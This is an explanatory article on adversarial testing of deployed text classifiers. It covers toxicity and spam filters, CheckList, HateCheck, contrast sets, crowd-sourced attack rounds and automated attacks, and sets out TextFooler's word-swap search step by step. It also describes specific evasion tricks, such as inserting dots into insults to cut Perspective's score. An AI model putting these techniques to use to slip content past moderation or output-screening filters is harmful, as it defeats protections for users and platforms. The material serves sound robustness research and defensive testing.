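# Adversarial testing and graceful degradation for deployed text classifiers

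## What a deployed text classifier does and how it fails

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to text, such as spam or legitimate, abusive or acceptable, accurate or misinformation. In a deployed system, other software acts on that label, often without a person checking it first, by moving an email to the junk folder, hiding a comment or blocking a chatbot's reply. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) gives the example of a bank that wants a classifier to check its chatbot's replies before customers see them, because a reply that reads as financial advice could make the bank liable.

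Every such classifier makes mistakes, and two practices limit the harm. Adversarial testing means searching for inputs that the model gets wrong, preferably before anyone else finds them. Graceful degradation means designing the system so that a failure reduces the quality of service in a planned and limited way.

### From message to action

Suppose a reader of a news site posts the comment "They are stupid and ignorant with no class". Software first cleans up the text by stripping formatting code, converting unusual characters to standard ones and perhaps putting everything in lower case. This step matters because senders can use formatting and stray characters to disguise words. *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett's account of email filtering from the early 2000s, lists spam with dots and invisible HTML comments inserted inside words. Some filters of the time removed these insertions before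 scanning and then counted their presence as further evidence of spam.

Next the software splits the text into tokens, the units the model works on, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. Each token becomes a list of numbers. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways of doing this. In its character-level model, the letter "c" becomes a row of zeros with a one in third place. In its word-level model, each word becomes 300 numbers learned in an earlier round of training. The neural network then transforms these numbers layer by layer. The character-level model had nine layers and produced a confidence score for each of 14 categories. Newer classifiers mostly use a different kind of network, the transformer, but follow much the same steps.

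A comment filter needs only a single score for each comment. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) tested the comment above on the public demonstration page of Perspective, a comment-scoring service that Google and its sister company Jigsaw launched in 2017. It received a toxicity score of 91%. The developers had trained the model on ratings from panels of ten people, so the score predicts how readers will perceive a comment. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) interprets a score of 0.7 as meaning that seven people in ten would perceive the comment as toxic. The score does not measure how toxic the comment is, so mild rudeness that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat.

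A threshold turns the score into a decision. If the site sets the threshold at 0.8, the software acts on this comment and leaves one scoring 0.79 alone. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses. Some filters use two thresholds. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes SpamBayes, an email filter based on token counts that sorts messages into spam, legitimate and unsure.

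The last step is the action taken on the classifier's output, which largely determines how serious a mistake is. The New York Times planned to use Perspective as a first pass that flags comments for its human moderators. A site could instead delete flagged comments outright. Fawcett makes the same distinction for email, where putting a legitimate message in a low-priority folder is an annoyance but deleting it on the server leaves the recipient no trace of it.

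### The comment filter and its numbers

Take an invented filter on a site that receives 100,000 comments a day, of which 2,000 are abusive. On a typical day it produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Acceptable | 980 | 97,020 | 98,000 |
| Total | 2,780 | 97,220 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of abusive comments that the filter flags, here 1,800 of 2,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable comments that it flags, here 980 of 98,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are abusive, here 1,800 of 2,780, or about 65%. About a third of the flagged comments a moderator reviews are therefore acceptable, even though the false-positive rate is only 1%, because acceptable comments outnumber abusive ones 49 to 1.

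Precision therefore depends on the traffic as well as the model. On a quiet day with 500 abusive comments in 100,000, the same filter with the same recall and false-positive rate would have a precision of about 31%. Swings this large do happen. Fawcett reports that the daily share of spam in one user's email ranged from 32% to 90% over a month.

Whether a filter is better than none can depend on how bad each kind of error is. For email, Fawcett assumes that wrongly blocking a legitimate message is about ten times as bad as letting a spam message through. If the comment site applied that ratio and deleted every flagged comment, counting each miss as one unit of harm, the day's errors would do 10,000 units of harm, 200 from misses and 9,800 from false alarms. Switching the filter off would do 2,000. Deletion beats no filter only if a false alarm is less than about 1.8 times as bad as a miss.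 Ten is probably too high for comments, which matter less to people than their email, and a moderator who checks the flags reduces the harm from each false alarm. Still, these figures are a good reason not to let a filter delete comments just because its recall is high.

### Four kinds of failure

An **ordinary error** is a mistake on a text of the same kind as the training texts. The 200 misses and 980 false alarms above are ordinary errors. Many follow a pattern. When Hosseini and colleagues changed the sample comment to "They are not stupid and ignorant with no class", Perspective still scored it at 0.84, above the invented threshold of 0.8. The insulting words apparently affected the score far more than the "not" that negated them.

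Training data can produce such a pattern even when its labels are correct. Perspective's early versions wrongly flagged comments that merely mentioned a race, religion or gender. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) attributes this to the training data, in which most comments containing such terms were labeled toxic, usually correctly in context, so the model learned to associate the terms themselves with toxicity. According to the same paper, Perspective improved greatly over its first three years. But Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, still found serious shortcomings in several categories of toxic language after a later update for which the developers had reported impressive results.

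**Distribution shift** is a difference between the texts a model was trained on and those it now receives. It can happen without anyone trying to fool the filter. Fawcett describes how "nigeria" and "assistance" were weak signs of spam until a wave of emails asked for help in moving money out of a Nigerian bank. In April 2003 a flood of spam advertised playing cards with pictures of Iraq's most wanted men, and soon afterwards the words peculiar to that campaign had lost most of their predictive value. Other words, such as "christmas", surge at a particular time of year. On the comment site, an election or a new slang insult could cause a similar shift.

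**Deliberate evasion** relies on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has written or altered so that the model mislabels them but a careful reader would still label them correctly. Hosseini and colleagues put one dot in "stupid" and one in "ignorant", and Perspective's score for the sample comment fell from 91% to 11%, though the comment was still readable. They also found Perspective somewhat robust to random misspellings, so typing errors are less of a danger than a person who tries several edits and keeps the one that works. Edits that lowered the score of one phrase tended to work in others too, so abusers could compile a dictionary of them.

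Evasion overlaps with distribution shift, and Fawcett counts spammers' tricks as one cause of drift in email. Unlike other causes of drift, evaders respond to repairs. Once a filter learns to recognize "st.upid", spammers will soon switch to another spelling, whereas seasonal changes in email, such as those around Christmas, are not a response to the filter.

**Unavailability** means that the classifier answers late or not at all, as in the Gmail outage of January 2026. The model itself may be as accurate as ever. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, separates value failures, where a system delivers the wrong result, from timing failures, where it delivers the result at the wrong time. This difference matters a lot for a comment filter because the surrounding software can detect a missing score much more easily than a wrong one.

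When ordinary error, distribution shift or evasion produces a wrong score, no error message comes with it. The score is a number between 0 and 1 like any other. High confidence doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) stresses that models give wrong answers to adversarial inputs with high confidence. In one example from Liang and colleagues, misspelling "film" as "flim" changed the classifier's output from "Film" with 99.6% confidence to "Company" with 99.0% confidence.

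When the classifier is unavailable, the software waiting for its score usually times out and raises an alarm, but only if someone has programmed it to do so. Software that treats a missing score as zero lets every comment through without reporting the failure.

Silent failures can look like improvements. Suppose half of the abusive comments the hypothetical filter used to catch now have dots in them and slip past. The filter flags 1,880 comments a day instead of 2,780, which makes the comment section seem less abusive on a chart of daily flags, even though recall has fallen from 90% to 45%.

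### Why accuracy on held-out data reveals little

Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on held-out data, labelled texts that they set aside before training. Potts's *Analysis methods in NLP* describes the usual procedure, in which developers create a dataset from a single process, divide it into a training part and a test part, develop the system on the first and measure it once on the second. Most of the problems with this method arise because the test texts come from the same source as the training texts.

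Average accuracy is also an insensitive measure of ordinary error. The comment filter labels 98.8% of comments correctly, but a program that flags nothing would score 98.0%. After the dots have spread and recall has halved, the filter's accuracy is still 97.9%. An average can also hide a bad pattern in what the model has learned. If most training comments that mention a religion are toxic, most such test comments will be too, and a model that flags comments merely for mentioning a religion will do well on them.

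Held-out data, almost by design, contains no distribution shift, because its texts are no newer or more unusual than the training texts. It also contains no evasion, because the people who wrote the texts were not reacting to this model. A test on stored files has no users waiting for results, so it does not show what happens when the service slows down.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, measured how wide the gap can be. They tested sixteen models that answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. This task differs from classification, but the models' developers had evaluated them in the same way. Jia and Liang added to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. The average score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%.

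People's scores also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%. Jia and Liang attribute much of this drop to unrelated mistakes, because their procedure kept the worst result from up to five altered versions of a paragraph, and a person is likely to make a mistake on at least one of five. With one added sentence picked at random, people scored 89.2%.

The ranking of the models also changed. The model that scored highest of the sixteen on the original questions fell from 81.1% to 39.4%, while another fell from 78.5% to 46.6% and then ranked first. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) uses two hypothetical classifiers to warn that the one that looks better without attacks may be the worse choice under attack. Held-out accuracy can therefore mislead even when it is used to choose between models, the purpose it seems best suited for.

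### The two practices and their origins

Adversarial testing adds a second test, using examples that developers suspect or know will be hard for their system. In Potts's version, they collect these examples, finish all development, and only then measure accuracy on the new set. The test doesn't have to involve an attacker; it might check whether the system handles negation or a new style of writing. Biggio and Roli give the security argument for testing early. They contrast proactive designers, who simulate likely attacks before release, with reactive ones, who wait for an attack and then repair the damage. Simulation covers evasion and many ordinary errors, but it covers only those shifts that somebody has thought of.

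No test catches everything, and what happens when something gets through depends on the design of the whole system. Fault tolerance aims to keep the service correct when a part fails. If one of two servers running the comment filter breaks down, the other takes over and readers notice nothing. Graceful degradation means accepting a worse service and planning how much worse it will be. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues describe a degraded mode that still offers some of the services users need, such as slow, limited or emergency service. The comment site might hold comments from new accounts until a moderator is free and publish the rest. It might also disregard the model's prediction when the score is too uncertain, which is called abstention. A brittle system, by contrast, works acceptably up to some limit and then fails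 suddenly and steeply.

In *Graceful degradation via versions* (2007), Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that fault-tolerant designs typically assume a limit on the number of simultaneous failures. The actual number sometimes exceeds that limit, so they consider graceful degradation a useful complement to fault tolerance. The problem is worse for classifiers because copies of a model make the same mistakes. Two servers running the same model give the same wrong score to "st.upid", so a spare copy helps when a server breaks down but doesn't correct the score. Using a different model may help less than one would hope. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which gave adversarial examples their name, found that images altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks trained on different data.

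The engineering tradition is by far the older of the two. In an 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine, quoted by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, Dionysius Lardner recommended checking a computation by having separate computers repeat it, preferably by different methods. The electronic computers of the 1940s and 1950s had unreliable parts, so engineers ran components in triplicate and took a vote. By 1967 Avižienis had combined such techniques into the idea of a fault-tolerant system.

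Biggio and Roli trace research on adversarial examples to work on text, though it became famous through images. In 2004 and soon after, two groups of researchers showed that a few careful changes to a spam email could fool the simple linear filters then in use and leave the message readable. The image work began a decade later and continues in papers such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Researchers returned to text in 2017, this time to study neural networks, with studies by Hosseini, Liang, Jia and their colleagues appearing within six months.

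The methods used to attack image classifiers did not work directly on text. A program can change every pixel of a photograph so slightly that nobody notices, but a letter can't be changed slightly. When Liang and colleagues applied a standard image attack to a description of a motorcycle, the classifier changed its label from a means of transport to a company, but the description became unreadable.

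## Test cases written by people

If an automatic edit makes a description of a motorcycle unreadable, the description no longer has a correct label to compare with the classifier's output. People who write test cases themselves can avoid this problem because they know what each sentence means and which label it should get. But writing takes time, and people working without guidance tend to test only a few things.

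### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method adapted from black-box testing in software engineering, where testers check a program's outputs without looking at its code. The tester fills in a table with three columns, one for each type of test. Each row is a capability the task requires, such as handling negation, knowing common words, coping with typing errors or following the order of events.

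A minimum functionality test is a set of short, simple texts with known labels, like the unit tests programmers write for a single function. For example, a sentiment model, which labels text as positive, negative or neutral, should label "This was a good flight" as positive. An invariance test makes a label-preserving change to a text, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline, and checks that the prediction stays the same. A directional test makes a change whose effect the tester can foresee. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make its sentiment score more positive. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure in an invariance or directional test only if the score moved by more than 0.1, to ignore trivial fluctuations.

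Invariance and directional tests need no labelled text, so a comment site could run them on yesterday's comments. But they only compare two predictions, and both can be wrong. If a filter misses an insult to Sharon and misses it again when the tester changes the name to Erin, it passes the invariance test.

Testers write templates to produce many cases at once. One of the negation templates is "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." Suppose {NEGATION} can be "didn't" or "can't say I", {POS_VERB} can be "love" or "like", and {THING} can be "food", "flight" or "service". The template then produces 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service", and the model should label all twelve negative. The failure rate is the share it labels as something else. Google's commercial sentiment model failed on 76.4% of the cases from this template.

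CheckList's software also helps build the word lists. The tester blanks out a word, as in "I really ___ the flight", and a language model suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The tester then sorts the suggestions by sentiment. If "regret" were put in the positive list, the template would produce "I didn't regret the flight" with the label negative, and the test would count a correct prediction as an error.

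In November 2019 Ribeiro and colleagues ran a large set of such tests on the sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, two transformer models they had trained on movie reviews. The table gives some of the failure rates in percent.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated criticism ("The food is not poor.") | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
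| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't.") | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Adding a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Changing a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Swapping two neighbouring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

These figures are years old and may not describe the services today, but the comparison with held-out accuracy is still useful. On held-out review sentences containing negation, BERT was right 91.5% of the time and RoBERTa 93.9%, yet both failed some very simple negation tests. Real sentences often contain other words that reveal the sentiment, so the models could probably classify them correctly without handling the negation.

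A test's failure rate is good enough for locating faults, but it doesn't estimate how many mistakes a user would see. The cases in a test all come from one or two templates, so a model that can't handle one pattern can fail 100% of them, even if that pattern is rare in real text. Ribeiro and colleagues also selected tests with high failure rates for publication.

Passing a test is also weak evidence. All three commercial services correctly labelled sentences of the form "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that this shows only that the services are fair enough to pass a simple test, not that they are fair. BERT failed the test. It always predicted negative when the template contained "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive when it contained "Asian" or "straight".

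### Does the method help testers?

Ribeiro and colleagues ran two user studies. In the first, they spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service in the table. That team already had its own test sets for negation and emojis, and customers had been reporting bugs for years. The team came up with roughly 30 tests, had time to implement about 20, and found many bugs it hadn't known about. Some of its ideas were new to the researchers, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implicit negation like "I wish it was good". There was no comparison group, and the researchers helped with the programming, so the study shows that an experienced team can still find new bugs but not how much CheckList helped.

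In the second study, eighteen people with some experience in language processing spent two hours testing a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked unaided for comparison, six received the list of capabilities, and six received the list and the template software.

| | Unaided | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests per person | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
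| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came from the list, which is easy to copy. The templates multiplied the number of cases by about forty but added less than one bug per person, a difference that could easily be due to chance with six people in each group. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found themselves, but someone who had written none of the tests later gave nearly identical ratings.

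A classifier's measured failure rate depends partly on who writes the test templates. In *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*, Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021) asked five annotators to write templates for an in-house detector of offensive content at Microsoft. Each worked alone from the same written guidelines and took between half a day and two days to write around twenty templates. The detector failed on 38% of the cases from one annotator's templates and on 20% of those from another's, with the other three in between. Two models' failure rates are therefore comparable only if both were run on the same tests.

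The correct label also depends on the guidelines, and it can change with the name in a template's slot. A template such as "{PERSON} is not {INSULT}", meant to produce acceptable text, would turn the single sentence on which Perspective failed into a proper test for the comment filter. But the guidelines that Bhatt and colleagues used count "Hitler was not brutal" as offensive. Somebody has to decide such cases before generating thousands of them.

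### HateCheck

Bhatt and colleagues had their annotators write only offensive texts, partly because acceptable text doesn't fit a template. Such a test measures misses but not false alarms. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a test suite for hate-speech detectors, covers both.

Röttger and colleagues began with 59 candidate tests for hate speech classifiers, drawn from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of organisations in Britain, Germany and the United States that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems remove counter speech, in which someone quotes a hateful remark in order to condemn it. The researchers dropped topics on which people disagree about the right label, such as humour, and kept 29 tests. Eighteen of these each cover a single form of hateful text, such as threats, slurs or words with altered spelling.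 The other eleven contain text that resembles hate but isn't, and the researchers wrote each of these cases by making a minimal change to a hateful one, such as turning "I hate immigrants" into "I love immigrants".

Most of the cases come from templates. Five trained annotators labelled each case, and Röttger and colleagues removed any case where fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with every other case from the same template. This left 3,728 cases. In December 2020 and January 2021 they tested two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja, and two BERT models they had trained on different collections of tweets. The table gives the percentage of cases each system classified correctly.

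| Test | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate: explicit negative emotion | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Hate: spaces between letters | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| Not hate: negated hate | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Not hate: counter speech quoting hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Not hate: reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
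| All hateful cases | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All non-hateful cases | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

Perspective caught nearly all explicit hate but also flagged almost every sentence that negated a hateful statement, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". SiftNinja classified 96.2% of these negated sentences correctly because it flagged very little text, and it caught only 9% of hate overall. Scores on the hateful and non-hateful cases therefore mean little separately.

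The overall score is even less informative. Because 69% of the cases are hateful, a program that flagged everything would score 69%, more than either BERT model did. On the comment site, where 2% of comments are abusive, the same program would be useless. The results also depend on the threshold, which Röttger and colleagues set at 0.5 for Perspective, while the comment site uses 0.8.

Röttger and colleagues also used templates to insert seven different groups into the same sentences, so any difference in accuracy must come from the name of the group. The first BERT model was right on 35% of the cases about women and about 70% of those about every other group. The second BERT model was right on 37% of the cases about disabled people. Perspective was right on about 80% of the cases for all seven groups.

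Translating a test suite can mean dropping or changing some tests. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) has 27 tests in each of nine languages and 25 in Mandarin. It leaves out reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of these languages, and adapts the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin, which don't use the Latin alphabet.

### Contrast sets

Both suites consist mostly of short, artificial sentences, and HateCheck's cases average nine words. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) starts instead from real examples in an existing test set. An expert makes a small edit to an example, often in several ways, to change its correct label, and the resulting group of texts is a contrast set. In one negative film review, the gags are "copious" but the film fails to connect with its audience. In the edited version, the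 gags are "hilarious" and the connection is deep, so the correct label is positive, but most of the other wording remains.

If a model labels a review negative because of an irrelevant word, it will get one of the two versions wrong, since the word appears in both but their correct labels differ. Gardner and colleagues measure this with contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model labels every text correctly. When each set has one original and one edited version, a model that relies entirely on the unchanged words gives both the same label, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero. Even a model that is right 90% of the time, with errors spread at random, gets all four texts in a set of four right only about 66% of the time.

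Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, and models performed up to 25% worse on them than on the original tests. About a week of one person's work produced roughly a thousand examples for many of the datasets. The researchers recommend that the people who build a dataset also write its contrast sets, since they know best what it should test. Like HateCheck, a contrast set can reveal a fault but can't prove that a model has none, because nobody can write out every possible edit.

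### Why both kinds of edit are necessary

Invariance tests edit a text without changing its correct label, while contrast sets use edits that do change it. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) names the fault that each exposes. A model is fickle if its label changes when the correct label stays the same, and obstinate if its label stays the same when the correct label changes. In 2017, Perspective was fickle about the dots inside the insults and obstinate about the added "not".

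A classifier that gives every text the same label passes all invariance tests and fails every contrast set, while a two-label classifier that switches at the slightest edit does the opposite. Real models fall between these extremes, and Chen and colleagues asked whether reducing a model's failures on one kind of test increases its failures on the other.

The main task in one study was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers trained BERT while randomly replacing words with synonyms, which should teach it to ignore harmless changes. The success rate of attacks that swap in synonyms fell from 36% to 11%. But the success rate of attacks that replaced one word with its opposite, which usually changed the correct label, rose from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, the success rate of these opposite-word attacks rose from 56% to 67%. In one example, a model was 99.3% confident that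 a sentence about employers followed from another sentence about employers. When the first word of the conclusion was changed to "employee", the model was 99.5% confident that it still followed.

Accuracy on the original examples barely changed for BERT. A team that ran only held-out and invariance tests would have seen a large improvement and released the model. It is uncertain how far this applies to a comment filter. Chen and colleagues chose tasks with pairs of sentences because replacing one word with its opposite is likely to break the relationship between them. They also tried a dataset of toxic comments but left it out because adding toxic words almost always succeeded as an attack and there was no trade-off to observe.

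### Collecting test cases against a live model

CheckList, HateCheck and contrast sets all depend on someone guessing where models go wrong. In another approach, writers find errors by submitting texts to the model, seeing its predictions and keeping the texts it misclassifies. Other people check the writers' labels. The developers then retrain the model on these texts, and the writers start again on the new version.

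In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) at Facebook asked crowd workers to fool a BERT model that detects offensive messages. They had first trained the model on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The workers tried to write messages that the model marked as safe but that would not be acceptable in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online. Each worker could earn up to five points per round, with two attempts at each point. The researchers collected 1,000 messages in each of three rounds, and from the second round on, a message had to fool both the original model and the latest one. For comparison, workers also wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a model.

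Profanity appeared in 18% of the messages in the comparison group, 2.6% of those from the first adversarial round and 1.2% of those from the third. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of the comparison messages and 9.8% of those from the third round. Workers also used figurative language, such as "snakes hiding in the grass", in which no single word is offensive.

Dinan and colleagues scored each model by F1, which combines precision and recall and is zero if the model catches no offensive messages.

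| Model | Wikipedia | Comparison messages | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained after round 1 | 81.3 | 83.0 | 71.8 | 0.0 | 32.1 |
| Retrained after round 2 | 78.9 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 0.0 |
| Retrained after round 3 | 78.0 | 83.7 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 |
| Retrained on comparison messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 68.6 | 31.8 | 13.7 |

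Retraining on the adversarial messages helped against later attacks much more than retraining on the same number of ordinary ones. It also lowered the score on the Wikipedia comments by about five points. The adversarial scores are rough because each round's test set contains only about 100 offensive messages.

Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed test suite such as HateCheck can't keep up with changes in language, and they suggest live datasets, which can keep growing. Examples are Dynabench, a platform for collecting texts that test current models, and the hate-speech data that Vidgen and colleagues gathered in rounds.

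### Is such a collection biased?

Gardner and colleagues object to writing tests with a particular model in mind. They argue that even looking at a model's predictions while editing steers the writer towards that model's quirks, when the purpose is to describe the task. They allow only a brief trial with a model at the start, to learn which kinds of edit are worth the effort.

The results from Dinan and colleagues support them. A model scores zero in the table where the messages were selected because they fooled it. In round 3, the model from round 2 scores 0.0 and the model from round 1 scores 32.1, although the later model had trained on more adversarial messages and did better in round 1. Anyone who chose between the two by their round 3 scores would pick the wrong one.

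One reasonable reply is that a team about to release a particular model wants to know that model's quirks, so for its purposes the bias is harmless or even welcome. Another is that the messages expose more than one model's quirks. The model that Dinan and colleagues retrained on the comparison messages played no part in the selection, yet its score still fell from 88.0 on ordinary messages to 13.7 in round 3. This result is only suggestive, since that model was also a BERT and had learned from the same Wikipedia comments. A test on an unrelated kind of model would give stronger evidence. Until then, it seems sensible to compare models on contrast sets and to use live collection to find faults in the model being released.

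### How good are people at fooling a model?

Live collection also assumes that people can fool the model without changing the correct label. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. They gave 43 crowd workers a total of 170 film reviews and a RoBERTa sentiment model with 93.8% accuracy. The workers could replace single words but not add or delete any, and they had to preserve the meaning and grammar. After each change, they saw the new prediction, and coloured highlighting showed which words most influenced it.

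The participants fooled the model on 48.8% of the reviews, and on 86% when they didn't have to preserve the meaning. Other people then rated the sentiment of the edited reviews and found that only 58% of the successful edits had kept the original sentiment. A little over a quarter of the reviews (58% of 48.8%) therefore probably yielded a valid adversarial example. TextFooler, a program that replaces important words with similar ones, fooled the model on 99.4% of the same reviews, and 93% of its successful edits kept the sentiment.

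People needed far fewer queries, averaging 10.9 for their valid examples against 515 for TextFooler. However, Mozes and colleagues didn't count the queries used for the highlighting, which replaces each word in turn and measures how the model's confidence changes. That takes one query per word, or about 200 for a 200-word review, so the real advantage is smaller. The workers also took nearly two hours on average to edit four reviews.

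The restriction to single words probably understated people's ability to fool the model. The same workers succeeded about 80% of the time when they could write a review from scratch, which is closer to what an abusive commenter does. The 58% result is more worrying for anyone planning a live collection, because the workers often lost the sentiment while watching the model's score, even though they had been told to keep it and had practised beforehand. Someone other than the writer should therefore also label each text.

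### Tests drafted by language models

CheckList used a language model to suggest words, which the tester then sorted. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) uses one called BART to write whole sentences. A program picks out the words that most influenced the classifier, say "stupid" and "worse", and can replace them with opposites such as "intelligent" and "better". BART then writes a new sentence around the replacements, and that sentence should have the opposite label. This was one of 41 automatic edits in the study. The edits that changed the label exposed the most errors in BERT classifiers in five of six comparisons. Many of these merged two texts, so the correct output was a mixture of labels, which a comment filter never has to produce.

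Human editing is still useful for testing more recent models. In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) ran CheckList-style tests on the large language models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since replaced by newer models. They edited 50 chat messages by hand, but used a script to insert typing errors. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o passed between 84% and 88% of each kind of test, and Gemini between 74% and 90%. A gap of four percentage points is only two messages, so only the larger differences deserve attention. Gemini did worst when the edit added a remark about the past, such as "Not sure how it was like before but now I'm so tired".

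Even careful people make mistakes when they write test cases. Under Racharak and colleagues' rule for negation, the edit should reverse the correct answer. But one of their examples changes "I'm so tired" to "I'm so not energetic", and another changes "common" to "not uncommon", and neither edit reverses the answer. A language model writing test cases could repeat such a mistake thousands of times before anyone noticed.

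Annotators working with Bhatt and colleagues found it hard to write templates from scratch, and people generally find it easier to check a label than to invent an example. Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose that software draft new templates from a small set of existing ones and people verify and label the drafts.

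## Test cases found by automated search

An attack program edits a text, submits it to the classifier and uses the output to choose the next edit, so it can find weaknesses that nobody thought to test for. It can work through thousands of texts without supervision, but it can only estimate whether an edit has changed a text's meaning.

### The four parts of an attack

In TextAttack, a software library for building and comparing attacks, each attack has four parts: a goal, the allowed edits, the constraints and a search method.

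The goal determines which errors count as successes. Against a topic classifier, any wrong label might count, but a spammer only cares about spam that passes as legitimate email. The choice of goal affects the results. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2024) introduced BODEGA, a benchmark that runs attacks on misinformation classifiers and scores them from 0 to 1. The best attack on a BERT rumour detector scored 0.20 when any changed decision counted, and 0.39 when the goal was to disguise rumours that the detector had caught, which is what a person spreading rumours wants.

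The allowed edits might be swapping a word for a synonym or misspelling it. Constraints reject edits that would spoil the text, such as replacing a verb with a noun. The search method determines which edits the program tries and in what order. The program can't try them all, since a comment of 20 words with ten synonyms for each has more than 10²⁰ versions.

The search also depends on what the tester can see. A tester with a copy of the model can compute gradients, which measure how quickly the score changes as each input number changes. A tester without a copy may see only scores, or only labels. With scores, the tester can see that an edit is helping when the score drops from 0.97 to 0.90, but with only labels, the tester can't tell until the label changes.

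Przybyła and colleagues assume that attackers can see the classifier's scores, know roughly what kind of model it is and can send unlimited queries. They acknowledge that platforms currently reveal almost nothing about their moderation systems, so these assumptions favour the attacker. The assumptions suit a developer, who has full access to the classifier and wants to find its faults before attackers do.

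### TextFooler on one short review

TextFooler needs only scores. Suppose a sentiment model gives the review "A charming film with a clever script" a score of 0.96 for positive, and a score below 0.5 means negative. (The scores in this example are invented.)

The program first removes each word in turn and records the new score. Removing "charming" lowers the score to 0.70, removing "clever" lowers it to 0.81, and removing any other word leaves it above 0.93. The program therefore ranks "charming" first and "clever" second. It ignores very common words such as "a" and "with".

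It then looks up words close to "charming" in a table of word vectors, in which synonyms have similar numbers. Suppose it finds "delightful", "lovely", "cute" and "charm". A grammar check removes "charm" because it is a noun here. Another program estimates how similar each edited sentence is to the original and rejects any that score too low. Suppose the other three pass.

TextFooler submits all three versions and gets scores of 0.95 for "delightful", 0.93 for "lovely" and 0.66 for "cute". None changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "cute", which lowered the score most, and moves on to "clever". With "cute" in place, "smart" scores 0.62, "ingenious" 0.68 and "crafty" 0.43. "Crafty" changes the label, so the program stops with "A cute film with a crafty script". If several words had changed the label, it would have chosen the version closest in meaning to the original.

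This attack took 14 queries: one for the original, seven for the removals and six for the synonyms. The search is greedy, so it keeps the best change at each step and never goes back. This uses fewer queries but can miss a pair of word changes that work only together. The new review is also less positive than the original, so a person should check that it still counts as positive.

### Editing letters, sentences and openings

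Przybyła and colleagues used BODEGA to compare TextFooler with attacks that make other kinds of edits. They ran eight attacks on classifiers for four tasks: detecting strongly partisan news articles, propaganda in single sentences, claims that the supplied evidence refutes, and rumours in Twitter threads. Each task had about 400 texts to attack.

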